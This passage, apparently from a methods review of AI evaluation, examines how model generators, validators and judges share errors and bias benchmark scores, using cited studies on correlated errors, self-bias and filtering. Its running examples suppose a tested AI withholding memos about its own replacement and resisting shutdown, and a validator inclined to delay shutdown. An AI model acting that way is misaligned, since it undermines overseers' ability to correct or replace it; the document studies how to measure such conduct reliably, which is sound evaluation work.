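The argument against relying on a related model as validator runs as follows:

1. A validator's approval is evidence for an item only if the validator would probably have rejected the item had it been bad.
2. Related models tend to miss the same faults.
3. If one model has let a bad item through, a related model will therefore probably let it through as well, so the second approval adds little.

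A filter in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) illustrates the first premise. A model scored 200 questions for relevance to the facts behind them, with a pass mark of 8 out of 10, and gave 190 of them full marks. The paper concludes that the filter screens out little, and doesn't treat passing it as evidence of quality beyond basic relevance. The high scores could mean that the questions were relevant or that the model was lenient, and the scores alone don't show which.

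Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 80% of them good, and a validator passes 95% of the good items and 30% of the bad ones. The tester then adds a second validator that is just as accurate on its own.

| Stage | Good items left | Bad items left | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After the first validator | 760 | 60 | 93% |
| After a second, independent validator | 722 | 18 | 98% |
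| After a second validator that passes 80% of the bad items the first passed | 722 | 48 | 94% |

A second approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by about 3.2 (95/30) if it comes from an independent validator, but by only about 1.2 (95/80) if it comes from the related one.

These figures treat each item as good or bad by itself, and faults of that kind may not matter much in the memo experiment. If 6% of the pairs were bad, they would account for only 6 points of the 12-point gap in withholding, even if the target withheld every version A memo in those pairs and no version B memo. A habit of the generator is more dangerous because it can affect nearly every pair. If the generator writes in a harsher tone whenever the memo is about replacing an AI, and the validator doesn't flag the tone in the first pair, it probably won't in the other 199. The 200 approvals then provide little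 more evidence about tone than one approval would.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Mistakes shared by the generator and the checker are easiest to recognise in arithmetic. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a test in which models continue a sequence. Three other models took turns as the reference for certifying items. One item passed only when Phi-4-reasoning was the reference, and the generator had made an arithmetic slip in 15 of its terms. The researchers found the slip in a check after the test, and suggest recomputing arithmetic rules with an ordinary program.

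*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated test-takers would show some of this excess, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and answer keys can contain mistakes.

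Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA:

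κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracy. The similarity score is 0 when the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and it is higher when their mistakes are more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, so a tester can't assume that a more capable validator will be more independent.

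A validator that works differently from a language model can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. These models and three language models judged the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies by the same criteria, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human ratings. They then took 84 of each decision model's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven datasets. On these cases, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts and the same wrong answer as the Decider in 86.5%. Independent errors would have given 50.3% and 47.9%. Those baselines are high because they allow for each judge's general habits, such as marking lower than people do.

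Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items that Jev confidently got wrong. The raters may also have followed conventions that nobody gave the models. On essays by language learners, the language models repeated the Decider's mistakes no more often than the baseline predicted. But for both decision models, the overall pattern persisted when Rao and Callison-Burch used more expensive language models or asked for more reasoning.

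*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are especially likely to miss their own mistakes. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After accounting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was to all the models, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself.

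A model that consistently approves its own work is therefore not necessarily a good choice for writing and checking items. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce text with a stated property and then to judge whether the text had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This pattern appeared only when comparing models. Within a single model, agreement on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. Ten models are also too few for a firm conclusion.

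All these researchers used questions with an accepted answer so they could count errors. Their results make it likely that models also share blind spots about tone or implied secrecy in a memo, but don't measure how often this happens.

### Keeping the items that worked

A tester can also make a test circular without using a validator. Järviniemi and colleagues revised their environments because the first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and they describe how such revision can lead to a false result.

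In one example, a tester writes a scenario that threatens the target with discontinuation and sees no misbehaviour. The tester keeps changing the scenario until the target misbehaves, then makes a copy without the threat. The target misbehaves less in the copy, and the tester concludes that the target had been protecting itself. But the rate of misbehaviour would probably have fallen anyway because of regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and that luck carries over only partly to the next measurement.

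Suppose that the threat of replacement has no effect on average, and that the target withholds 12% of memos in both versions across all possible drafts, though the rate varies with each draft's wording. The tester tries many drafts of version A, keeps one with a rate of 24%, and edits it to make version B. If half of the wording's extra effect remains after the edit, version B will have a rate of about 18%, and the tester will see a 6-point gap that came entirely from the choice of draft. If none of it remains, the gap will be 12 points. Running the chosen draft again would show whether its high rate was a chance result of one run, but it wouldn't reveal this problem, because the draft's wording really does lead the target to withhold 24% of the time.

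As a precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of their factors, rather than on the one combination most likely to cause misbehaviour. For the memos, this would mean choosing drafts by their combined rate in versions A and B, so that lucky wording would be as likely to raise one as the other. They also tested revisions on randomly chosen models, because a scenario tuned to one model could likewise make that model look worse than the rest.

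They think these steps largely protect their comparisons between factors, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well the steps worked. A tester who wants more assurance could settle on a recipe for writing memos, generate new pairs from it, and keep all of them whatever the target does.

Automated pipelines can select on the outcome without anyone intending it. For example, if Petri's auditor rolls conversations back more often when the scenario contains a threat, the final transcripts may exaggerate the threat's effect. The benchmark generator in *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) rejects question templates that reverse the expected performance gap between models. The paper argues that this introduces no bias, since the rule rejects nothing else and doesn't affect the ranking of other models. The rule may well remove bad templates, but it also removes the results that would count against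 the expected order, so the finished test is poor evidence for that order.

### Validators that resemble the target

When a tester asks a copy of the target how it understood an item, the copy's similarity to the target helps. If the target mistakes Alder for an employee, the copy will probably do the same, and the tester wants to detect that misreading.

Similarity between models makes a check less reliable when the checking model has to decide which answers are correct. Kim and colleagues used some of the models in their data to mark the others. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they sometimes marked right answers as wrong.

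Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. On average, a judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the models' similarity to that judge. Part of this correlation reflects ability, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for the Qwen model).

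A similar bias could affect the choice of safety scenarios. A validator might have to decide whether a shutdown scenario gives the target a legitimate reason to delay. A validator inclined to delay shutdown would probably find such reasons in more scenarios, and might discard the scenarios most likely to expose the same inclination in the target.

Whether an overlap matters depends on the conclusion the tester wants to draw. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote questions about preferences that a persona should leave unchanged, and was also one of the eight models tested. Personas shifted its answers less than those of most other models, so the overlap probably didn't exaggerate the paper's main finding that such shifts occur. It could still have made GPT-5.5 look better than it should in a comparison with the other seven.

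### Whether checking is easier than writing

Model validators can be useful when checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much a validator could raise the share of correct answers by removing the ones it rejected. The first validator in the table above would raise that share by 13 percentage points. Validators were more useful for sudoku, logic and mathematics than for questions of fact or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Models gained least from checking their own answers. When a different model checked the answers, it accepted more wrong ones if its own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

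Checking a memo involves both kinds of problem. Confirming that it announces a replacement on Friday is like checking a sudoku. Deciding whether the two versions differ in any other way that matters is more like recalling a fact, because the validator has to identify a side effect that the generator missed. Better generators may also make faults harder to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a study of checking difficult mathematics, found that all three validators caught errors more easily in the weakest model's answers than in those of the two stronger models.

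Jin and colleagues found a way to make a model better at checking its own work. Asking it to answer again without seeing its first answer did little, since the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time. They got better results when they used a disagreement between the two answers to identify one visual detail that would decide between them. A fresh copy of the model then examined that detail without seeing either answer. This check overturned 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The same model did every step, so the improvement came from changing the question it had to answer. But the procedure needs a disagreement, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

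For the memos, the tester can supply the question instead. The tester could blank out the program names, shuffle the order, and have a model pick the angrier-sounding memo in each pair. If it picks version A in far more than half of the pairs, the versions differ in tone. The tester still has to think of asking about tone, but the finding would hold even if the model would not flag an angry memo as a problem.

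### Whether different developers are independent enough

Another reply is to use models from different companies. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) argues that its generator, tested models and judges "share no training pipeline", and that this "breaks the circularity". The claim is doubtful because the generator was GPT-5 Mini and the tested models included GPT-5. The paper also argues that mistakes in the reference answers affect all models equally and so leave the rankings intact. But if some models share those mistakes, they will gain from them, as models did from the judges' mistakes in Kim and colleagues' data.

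Recent measurements show substantial overlap in the errors of models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The design effect applies to judges as it does to items, so these three are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's own models were (0.40).

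*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with somewhat older models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using judges from different families helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 judge configurations on checking product data. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, but all 21 were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

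These correlations imply less overlap than the 80% in the table. If a correlation of 0.56 held among bad items, the second validator would pass about 69% of the bad items that the first had passed, and 95% of the items that passed both would be good. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones. An equally accurate second validator with so little overlap would raise the share of good items to 97%, but the small models were right only 66% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the leading models.

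Mixing the two kinds gave inconsistent results. On general preference data, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety data, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A tester would do better to measure how much two validators' errors overlap on items with known faults than to infer the overlap from who made the validators.

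### Whether people are any better

Human reviewers also share errors, so their votes aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same sentences, roughly twice as many as the models. This comparison probably favours people, because Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, which hides any mistake that most of them shared. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing at random from the pooled answers, which can't reveal whether particular groups of people tend to err together.

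*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a larger difference in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, two forecasters who answered "about 50%" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The human range comes from other research, so the two figures may not be comparable.

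When people validate items, whether they share errors with the generator matters more than whether they share errors with one another. A single reviewer who misses 30% of the bad items is as useful as the independent validator in the table if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first validator's. Rao and Callison-Burch provide some evidence that human and model judgments differ in this way. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the models agreed more with one another than with the human ratings.

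Human reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent of models, because models learn from what people write. Spiro compared how far models and human forecasters overestimated the chance of events in each of five subject areas. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, though five areas is a very small sample. A reviewer who has read the same stories about machines that resist being switched off may also find it natural for a memo about replacing a machine to sound hostile.

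## What model writers and model filters do to benchmark scores

A model validator can pass faulty items and reject good ones. If the good items it rejects are ones that models tend to get wrong, models will score too high on the remaining test. To measure either error, researchers need reliable judgments of every item, and those judgments can't come from a model. Nobody has them for shutdown scenarios, but linguists have something close for grammar because they can ask native speakers which sentences sound right.

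### Replacing native speakers with models

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) uses such judgments to study what happens when models take over validation. Its items are minimal pairs, each made up of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label marking one as acceptable. A tested model gets the pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The labels are sometimes doubtful. One English pair marks "James is pleasant to flee from" as acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" as unacceptable, but half of the people who judged it disagreed with the label.

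About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Tang and Qu counted a label as rejected if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. A rejected label may still be right in some dialects.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked every pair in two ways, which gave six validators. In the forced choice, the model picked the better sentence, as the human judges had. In the rating, it scored each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing its partner. A majority vote of the three models' forced choices served as a seventh validator. For comparison, Tang and Qu drew panels of one, three and five people from the same judges, and scored both the panels and the models against the majority of the remaining judges. They repeated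 the draw 1,000 times. They had fixed the analysis and the success criteria before running any validator.

The results for the English pairs look contradictory at first:

| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Share of rejected labels caught | Share of flagged pairs that people had rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| Single models, forced choice | 94–95% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
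| Single models, rating | 81–90% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

The forced-choice models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, yet caught far fewer of the rejected labels than one person. This is possible because only 19 of the 348 pairs had rejected labels. A validator that approved every pair would catch none of the 19 and still agree with the majority on about 329 pairs, or 95%, so agreement depends almost entirely on how a validator labels the good pairs. One person catches nearly half of the rejected labels, but five of every six pairs that person flags are fine. The models seldom departed from the label, so they raised few false alarms but caught only two to four of the rejected labels.

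One person still isn't a good validator. On F1, a score that combines the last two columns, one person got 0.24, the forced-choice models got 0.15 to 0.22, and the best model using ratings got 0.25. With only 19 rejected labels, differences of that size mean little. Tang and Qu preregistered a test of whether the best model validator would fall clearly below a panel of three people. It fell 0.08 below, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 below to 0.15 above, which counted as a "weak pass" under their protocol. The forced-choice models did better on the French pairs, where they caught 38 to 46% of the rejected labels and one person caught 50%.

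Tang and Qu later tried a third prompt, which showed the validator the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. Of the three prompts, this is the closest to what a validator of safety scenarios usually does, since that validator is also told what the item is supposed to measure. The models caught 28 to 40% of the rejected English labels, but with more false alarms. Their F1 was at best about the same as one person's.

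### The good items that the filter removed

Random mistakes by a validator would remove some items from a benchmark without favouring any model. To check whether the mistakes were random, Tang and Qu tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using a second protocol they had fixed before scoring any model. They looked only at pairs whose labels people supported, and compared those a validator flagged with those it accepted. Their main filter was Gemini's ratings, which had the highest F1 on the English pairs.

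The ten models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the flagged pairs (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1). Accuracy was lower on flagged pairs in all 70 combinations of a tested model and a validator. In one French pair, about a painter's oils, acrylics and watercolours, 11 of the 12 native speakers preferred the word *matériaux* to *médiums*. All seven validators flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models got it wrong.

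Removing such items raises the average score by the share removed times the accuracy gap between the removed and remaining items. Gemini's filter raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random changed nothing. The 5.6-point rise mostly reflects the French data, which supplied 341 of the 364 good pairs the filter flagged. The ten models' published scores rise on average by about 2 points in English and 6 in French.

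The French filter removed 426 pairs, but people had rejected the labels of only 85 of them. It also kept 27 pairs whose labels people had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the tested models, scored 87.9% on the full French set, 94.4% on the filtered set, and 91.0% when Tang and Qu instead removed the pairs that people had rejected.

The models ranked in almost the same order whether Tang and Qu used no filter, the human filter or the model filter, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping places. The model filter mainly hid weaknesses that the tested models shared, so it would have made little difference to a developer choosing between them. But it would have made a developer too optimistic about whether any of them had mastered French grammar.

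Some of the gap probably doesn't come from models resembling one another, because a pair that confuses one judge may confuse everyone. In a check added after the main analysis, Tang and Qu found that the tested models were 13.7 points less accurate on pairs flagged by one person, 19.5 points less accurate on pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings, and 21.7 points less accurate on pairs flagged by a majority of three people. Most of the gap for Gemini would therefore have appeared with one human validator too, and about 6 points seem specific to the model. The forced-choice models had larger gaps, of 27 to 32 points.

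The replication used 756 Dutch pairs and fixed the validators, main filter, tested models and success criteria in advance. Its human verdicts were somewhat different in kind, because Dutch speakers had rated single sentences on a seven-point scale. The main filter's gap was 13.4 points (5.4 to 21.1), and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did (0.7 to 2.5). But pairs flagged by a single rater were also 8.5 points harder, and only one of the seven validators had a clearly larger gap than that.

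The finding that model filtering raises scores therefore seems solid. The finding that it raises them more than human filtering depends on the French data, where the difference averaged 3.4 points. In English and Dutch, the two kinds of filter produced almost identical average scores. The French judgments were also less consistent than the English ones and fell below the minimum reliability that Tang and Qu had set for their first test.

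Tang and Qu acknowledge that they used only three datasets and a few prompts, and tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters. They don't show why the errors coincide, but they suspect that validators and tested models are trained on similar text, so a sentence that a validator rates as unnatural is also improbable under the tested model. They advise sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them, since many will be valid and hard.

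### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

The generator determines the items' topics, wording and often their correct answers, while a filter can only select from the finished items. If the generator is also one of the models under test, it may gain an advantage over the others.

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this self-bias by having seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take their own tests and each other's. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test to get a relative score. Self-bias is the model's relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-made test. Suppose a model scores 77% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, and 60% on the human-made test, where they also average 60%. Its relative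 scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

The real averages were 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models seemed to do badly on machine-made tests in general. Yuan and colleagues traced this to the human-made tests used for comparison, which had probably been in those models' training data, inflating their scores.

To find the causes, they changed one part of a test at a time. A model might do well on its own test because it understands its own style, so they had each model reword human-written questions. It might choose topics it is good at, so they kept its questions but replaced their wording and the answer key. Or it might put mistakes into the key and repeat them when it takes the test, so they kept the human questions and had the model write the answer key.

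Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% of the three factors' combined effect on self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Topic accounted for 18% and 11%, and style for 15% and 9%. These shares are rough because the three effects add up to more than the self-bias they are supposed to explain, and because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the models' questions when human annotators should have done so.

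Yuan and colleagues reduce self-bias by having several generators correct one another. The generators pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. A program then combines their tests, giving more weight to tests whose results agree with the combined results, and recalculates the weights until they stabilize. Across tasks and methods, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the machine-made and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

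Most of the improvement came from pooling. In mathematics, correcting topics, wording and keys reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, while combining the tests reduced it to 0.022 and weighting them lowered it further to 0.014. Pooling helps partly because each model then wrote only a fraction of the questions. Yuan and colleagues don't examine one risk of the weighting. If most generators share a mistake, a test that avoids it will agree less with the rest and lose weight. The better match with human-made tests suggests that this did not outweigh the benefits here.

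#### Writing compared with grading

Translation has no answer key, so a model can also favour itself when it grades. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated this advantage from the one a model gets by writing the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, including Bemba, spoken mainly in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes. Each model then translated all the texts into English.

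Xu and colleagues ranked the three translations of each text and compared each model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. The table gives each model's advantage on its own test in places, where 1 would mean moving from second place to first.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, and a separate metric grades | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
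| Grades translations of human-written texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes the texts and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Grading produced more self-bias than writing for all three models. When a model did both jobs, it ranked itself above both competitors on average, so each of the three tests had a different winner. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two advantages compound. The table only partly supports this, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves slightly less when they did both jobs than when they only graded. However, the grading figures come from different texts, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

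The writing advantage seems to come from repetitive text. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts turned into long repetitions of the same words, and Gemini was somewhat better than the others at leaving these repetitions out when translating. When a model wrote a reference translation along with each text, it also tended to write texts that were easier for it to translate.

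The writing advantage was smaller with the 50 most varied of a model's 200 texts than with the 50 most repetitive. It fell from 0.24 to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude. When the models also graded, using the varied texts made no significant difference for GPT-4.1, presumably because most of its advantage came from grading.

Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. In a second task, where the models wrote and graded open-ended chat questions, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean. GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.21 places in both languages, about as much as in Bemba (0.22), although Xu and colleagues describe self-bias as near zero in such widely used languages.

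A test can also show low self-bias because scores have little room to rise. On translation from Chinese to English, all three models gave one another nearly perfect marks, so none could gain much from self-bias. Xu and colleagues also had no human rankings of these translations and used the other models' rankings instead, which would hide any bias that all three shared.

### Valid items that were too easy

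A model-written test can be easier for every model, including those that had no part in writing it. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests written by people. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both include items edited in ways that should change the answer.

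Getting valid items took a lot of work. One author read the output of each promising prompt and revised the instructions. The final prompt for DROP produced valid questions in all 16 cases of a trial, but in only 89% of a sample of 100. For CondaQA, the final validity rate was 73%.

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 researchers in the field which versions followed the guidelines better, without saying which were machine-made. The researchers often preferred the generated versions, but they preferred the human ones for one kind of edit to the DROP questions. A designer relying only on these preferences would reasonably have approved most of the generated material.

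On DROP, five models from several developers scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, the gain ranged from less than 1 point to 14. The generated CondaQA questions also changed the models' ranking. Llama 3.3 had the highest rate of answering a question correctly across all four versions of a passage on the human-written set, at 51%, but the lowest on the generated set, at 36%.

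People wrote longer CondaQA questions than the model did and interpreted the instructions in more varied ways. Gill and colleagues suggest that this made some human items harder and made them look less correct than the generated ones. The detailed prompts that kept the generator within the guidelines may also have made its items simpler. Part of the difference could come from filtering, since Gill and colleagues dropped generated questions on which human annotators disagreed, and ambiguous questions tend to be difficult. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer generators may write harder items. Still, the result shows that a reader's approval of an item may not reflect its difficulty, which affects the benchmark score.

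### Questionnaire items tested on people

Model-written items have done well in several studies that tested them on human respondents. Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2026), in *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE*, asked five models to write personality questionnaires covering five standard traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Before anyone had answered the items, their software converted each one into a numerical summary of its meaning, removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest, and dropped items that didn't stay in a stable group.

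They then gave each questionnaire, with 28 to 35 items, to a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, 4,964 people in total. The answers to each questionnaire formed five groups, as they should if the items measured five traits. For three of the generators, every item belonged to its intended trait. One of the others misplaced one item and the other misplaced two. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues say that this is evidence about internal structure only, and that the software can't replace expert review or comparisons with other measures. The models' training data also includes a great deal about these five traits, so writing items for less familiar constructs may be harder.

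They describe one such construct, trust in health advice from AI, which other researchers studied. Those researchers made a ten-item scale with the same software, then had experts and lay readers review it. Among 385 people in the UK, the scale predicted how much people relied on such advice better than an established scale did.

Tests with right and wrong answers have also held up fairly well. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of five tests, in which respondents read a short scenario and choose, for example, what a person is feeling or how best to respond. Across five studies, 467 people took an original test and its new version. Schlegel and colleagues found the two equally difficult on average, within the margin they had set. They could not establish equivalence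 on other measures, such as clarity, realism and internal consistency, but all the differences were small. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46, which is good evidence of overlap but low for tests meant to be used interchangeably.

Studies of machine-made exam questions have given mixed results. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) is a field study in which about 500 students in 20 courses answered machine-made questions. These were somewhat easier than expert-written questions but better at separating strong students from weak ones. In *Looks good on paper*, 109 university lecturers chose questions for a mock exam, and 45% of their choices were machine-made, so they evidently saw little difference in quality. But according to Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues' summary of the results, the machine-made questions were easier and worse at separating students.

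In *Generating Better Items for Cognitive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) used GPT-3 to write questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The new questions usually distinguished between respondents better than the human-written originals did. However, only 92 of the 400 generated questions had passed expert review, and the comparison used answers from only 18 people.

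#### Why human respondents make a difference

These studies avoid much of the circularity because their evidence comes from people's answers. If a model writes a bad extraversion item, another model may approve it because it sounds like extraversion. But a thousand people will answer it according to their own lives, not the generator's idea of extraversion, and their answers won't correlate with the rest of the scale. *Looks good on paper* could contradict the lecturers for the same reason, since they had only judged how the questions looked.

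Simulated respondents don't provide the same independence. A model trained on text in which talkative people tend to be sociable can give answers that link the two traits, even if nothing in the model corresponds to extraversion. The usual statistics may not reveal the problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used as survey respondents, examines a score for how similar the structures of two sets of answers are. Researchers conventionally treat 0.85 as a fair match, but random structures could exceed that score with simulated respondents on a questionnaire with 17 items and three traits.

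When a test measures models, people can't answer in their place, because an item that measures extraversion in people may measure something else in a model. People can still provide an outside measurement to compare with the models' answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a questionnaire with 906 ratings of their behaviour by 151 people. As the title indicates, the two did not match well, which a tester with only the questionnaire could not have noticed.

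### From grammar and translation to safety scenarios

When faults are rare in any test, a validator can miss most of them and still have a high agreement rate, so a high rate is poor evidence that it can find faults in safety scenarios.

The direction of the filtering effect is much less certain. On a grammar test, removing items that are difficult for models raises their scores. But a safety test's score is a rate of misconduct, and nobody has measured whether targets misbehave more or less in the scenarios that validators reject. Suppose a validator rejects a fifth of the shutdown scenarios, and the target resists shutdown in 31% of those but in only 12% of the rest. The true rate is about 16%, but the tester reports 12%. If the target instead behaved well in the rejected scenarios, filtering would make it look more dangerous than it is.

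Stable rankings would be of little use here, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it resists shutdown. The grammar results also don't show that filtering would preserve the difference between two versions of a memo. A validator might keep only the pairs with a blunt threat, which could have a larger or smaller effect than a subtle one.

Self-bias from writing is probably weaker in safety scenarios than in the translation experiments, because testers usually write scenarios in English, where models produce more varied text. But it may not disappear, since the slant of Bloom's political questions varied so much among the four models that generated them. Scenarios could also lose difficulty by following the behaviour's description so closely that the target immediately sees what is at stake. This could raise or lower scores.

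In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the largest cause of self-bias was wrong answers in the answer key. A scenario like the memo has no key, but a judge that shares the target's mistaken view of acceptable conduct can distort the score in much the same way.

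## Whether a model judge responds to the construct

In the memo experiment, the judge's verdict should change if the tester edits a record so that the target no longer sends the memo, but not if the tester only reformats the record.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turned these two requirements into measurements. They compare a judge's verdict on an item with its verdict on an edited copy:

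- Invariance, *S*, is how often the judge keeps its verdict after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged.
- Sensitivity, *R*, is how often the judge changes its verdict after an edit that changes the construct.

A judge that answers "withheld" to every record has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both are useless despite a perfect score on one measure. Averaging the two measures doesn't help, because both judges average 0.5, and so does a judge that tosses a coin. Any judge that changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit has *R* = 1 − *S*, so a tester should check how far *R* exceeds 1 − *S*.

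The memo experiment needs a specific invariance test because the judge reads the memo as well as the target's actions. Suppose that in both versions the target withholds 12% of the memos and sends another 12% several hours late. If the judge counts late memos as withheld only in version A, where the memo announces the target's own replacement, it will report 24% for version A and 12% for version B. To detect this, the tester can take finished records and change only which program the memo says the office will replace. The verdicts should stay the same because the target's actions haven't changed.

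Low sensitivity would lead the tester to underestimate the effect of the threat. If the judge missed a third of the withheld memos in both versions, true rates of 36% and 18% would appear as 24% and 12%.

### Edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues chose a construct that a few words can change, which is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One of their examples is the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". A scope edit widens the claim, for instance by changing "this basin" to "all basins". A strength edit makes the claim more definite, for instance by dropping "may" or adding "substantially".

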